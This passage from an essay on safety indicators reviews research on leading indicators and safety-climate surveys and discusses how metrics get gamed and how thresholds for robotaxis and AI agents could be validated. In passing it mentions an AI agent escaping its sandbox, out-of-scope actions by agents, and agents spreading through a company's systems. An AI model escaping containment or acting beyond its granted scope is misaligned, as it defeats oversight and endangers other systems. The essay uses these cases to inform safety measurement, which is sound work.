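Safety specialists distinguish leading indicators, which are supposed to change before an accident, from lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. The number of overdue repairs is a leading indicator, and the number of injuries is a lagging one.

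The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is less clear than it sounds. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, notes that an inquiry into BP's refineries at one point tied lagging indicators to injuries, incidents and property damage, but then also counted failed alarms and unexpected leaks. Similarly, an AI agent's escape from its sandbox is a lagging indicator of the sandbox's failure and a leading indicator of an attack on somebody else.

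*Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) covers 48 workplace studies published since 2010, mostly in construction and energy, that compared leading indicators with safety outcomes. In 27 studies, at least some of the indicators were associated with better outcomes. One study found no effect, and in the other 20 the effect was unclear.

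None of the 48 studies was a controlled experiment, so they can't establish that improving an indicator prevents accidents. The reviewers judged 41 of them to have a moderate or high risk of bias. The studies also used such different methods that the reviewers couldn't combine the results into an average effect. Only two studies tested audits and inspections, the closest match to the nine checks above, and one of those found no relationship with outcomes.

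There is more evidence on surveys of "safety climate", which is what employees think of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) combined the results of earlier studies in *Safety Climate and Injuries* and found that groups with a better climate had fewer injuries afterwards. The correlation was −0.24, where −1 would mean that climate predicted injuries perfectly and 0 that it didn't predict them at all.

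A correlation of −0.24 doesn't help an auditor much. If climate scores and injuries both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, about 58 per cent of the groups in the worse-scoring half would later have more injuries than the typical group, compared with 50 per cent of groups picked at random.

The strength of the link also seems to depend on the workplace. Beus and colleagues estimated that it could range from −0.65 to 0.18, so the survey might predict injuries well in some places and not at all in others. Injuries predicted later climate slightly better than the reverse, at −0.29, perhaps because people lower their opinion of a workplace after someone gets hurt. A bad score may therefore reflect past accidents as much as it predicts future ones.

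Employees' views of how committed their managers were to safety were the most dependable predictor, at −0.30 with a range of −0.41 to −0.18. The result for questions about safety procedures, 0.19, had the opposite sign from what was expected, but it came from only four results and the range included zero. An auditor who checks only whether procedures exist may be missing the more useful measure.

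### Which questions predicted incidents

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, tested questions that resemble several of the nine signs. They surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a chemical company in 2007 and compared the answers with the incidents at each site over the following year. The table gives the correlations for two types of incident. A negative number means sites with better answers had fewer incidents.

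| What employees were asked about | Moderate environmental releases | Minor fires and explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Good routine housekeeping | −0.42* | −0.44* |
| Prompt correction of safety problems | −0.29* | −0.34* |
| Preventing large backlogs | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Preventing tolerance of repeat findings | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Investigating every incident | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Preventing improper bypassing | −0.02 | −0.02 |
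| Operators' power to act or shut down | 0.06 | −0.05 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The question about repeat findings comes closest to checking for faults that return after a fix. Its correlations were in the expected direction, but with only 62 sites they were too weak to rule out chance. The question about bypassing, which resembles removing a safeguard, predicted nothing. That doesn't prove bypassing is harmless, because a question can be predictive only if answers differ between sites and employees know the truth. The study also had to leave out severe incidents because the company had so few.

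Even the significant results may be due to chance. The study compared 12 questions with 12 kinds of incident in the following year, giving 144 correlations. If the survey had no predictive value, about seven should have reached significance by chance, and five did. All five involved housekeeping or prompt correction, so they may reflect real relationships, but they need to be confirmed at another company.

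A later study didn't confirm them. Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, surveyed 748 people in an oil and gas company in the Middle East and compared 36 departments' answers with 12 years of records. General safety climate had no significant relationship with recorded events in any year. Answers to questions specifically about leaks, fires and equipment failures had no significant relationship with events in the two years after the survey.

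Surprisingly, departments that had suffered more leaks, fires and equipment failures in 2010, 2011 and 2013 rated their safety higher in 2018. Payne and colleagues think managers may have made improvements after the earlier events. But 36 departments are too few to detect a weak link, and the company often assigned an event to the department that had to fix it instead of the one where it happened. Payne and colleagues also had to leave out about a third of the 1,834 recorded events, mainly because the entries named no department or were too vague to classify.

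Surveys also go out of date. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) examines how long a survey continues to predict incidents. The study used data from 42 chemical plants over four years. Surveys predicted incidents best in the first month and less well over the next two, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. Mindy Bergman, who led the research, said a survey had "basically no predictive power" from four months out. If that also holds for AI companies, an annual staff survey would be little help in predicting incidents for most of the year.

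Some studies report much stronger links. *Enhancing hospital safety* estimates the effect of climate on "safety performance" at 0.62. But safety performance is not the same as the number of accidents, and according to the study, researchers have not yet established that a better climate causes better results.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that AI companies should copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes anonymous reports and doesn't assign blame. Such a system can reveal hazards that nobody had thought to count. It is less suitable for measuring how common a hazard is, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. Research by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley suggests that airlines learn from close calls, but it doesn't show that the number of reports predicts accidents.

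### How indicators stop working

Once a metric affects someone's bonus or a release date, it may improve without any change in safety. In the example of the AI agent, the fourth review finds 48 out-of-scope actions in 10,000 runs. If the company adds 15,000 runs on tasks where nothing can go wrong, the rate falls from 4.8 to 1.9 per 1,000 and the agent meets its original limit again, without anyone falsifying a record. An auditor can guard against this by keeping the metric's definition fixed, counting each kind of task separately and reading a random sample of the raw logs.

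A company can also be misled by an accurate measure of the wrong risk. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, a review panel found that BP had relied too much on its low injury rate as evidence of safety, although falls and cuts have different causes from explosions. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* concludes that measures of workers' everyday safety don't necessarily reflect the danger of a major release of hazardous material. A low overall crash rate can mislead a robotaxi company in the same way.

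Reports may fall because people have stopped reporting problems, even if the problems continue. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Payne and colleagues (2010) write that people who report problems may also face hostility from colleagues, extra work or a reputation as troublemakers.

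A rise in reports isn't always bad news, because it can come from more honest reporting. In the oil and gas survey, people who rated the safety climate more highly said that slightly fewer injuries had gone unreported, with correlations of about −0.1. A company that improves its safety climate could therefore see more reports, and a manager who punished people for the rise would discourage them from reporting honestly.

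One way to tell whether faults are becoming more common or staff are reporting a larger share of them is to plant harmless faults and count how many staff report. Suppose staff report 30 of 100 planted faults one year and 60 of 100 the next, while reports of real faults rise from 60 to 120. If staff report real and planted faults at the same rate, there were about 200 real faults in each year, and reports doubled because staff got better at finding or reporting them.

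The checks can become routine too. Barkett and colleagues argue that new rules alone are unlikely to prevent normalization of deviance, because it works through people who follow the rules. A team could fill in a form on all nine signs every month, mark two red each time and come to regard two red signs as normal. Adding another check after every incident can make this worse. *Rasmussen and practical drift* lists long procedures among the causes of drift, particularly when nobody tells staff why a check was added. A few checks that can stop a release are likely to work better than a long list that people learn to click through.

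### Thresholds for robotaxis and AI agents

None of this evidence validates a threshold for robotaxis or AI agents. The 48 studies in the 2024 review measured workplace safety in industries such as construction, energy and mining. Barkett and colleagues describe their work on AI companies as mainly conceptual and call for empirical studies. The 30 per cent limit in the example is invented. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense given how quickly its agents spread through Hugging Face's systems, but one attack isn't enough to tell whether the right limit is 10, 30 or 60 minutes.

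To validate a threshold, researchers would have to fix it in advance, record which teams exceed it, and compare the share of teams above and below it that have a serious incident. Suppose 10 per cent of teams below the threshold have a serious incident within a year, and 20 per cent of those above it do. A study would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If incidents were rarer, it would need many more.

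There are too few robotaxi companies for such a study. Researchers could compare cities or software versions instead, but cars in different cities often share the same software and managers, so their failures would not be independent. AI agents are better suited to the study, because a large company may have hundreds of teams that use them with different settings. The company could record each team's unapproved permissions and unanswered objections now, then count out-of-scope actions and near misses over the next few months. Until then, a company can still set and enforce a limit, as long as it treats the limit as a judgement about acceptable risk and doesn't claim to know that the system is safe below it.
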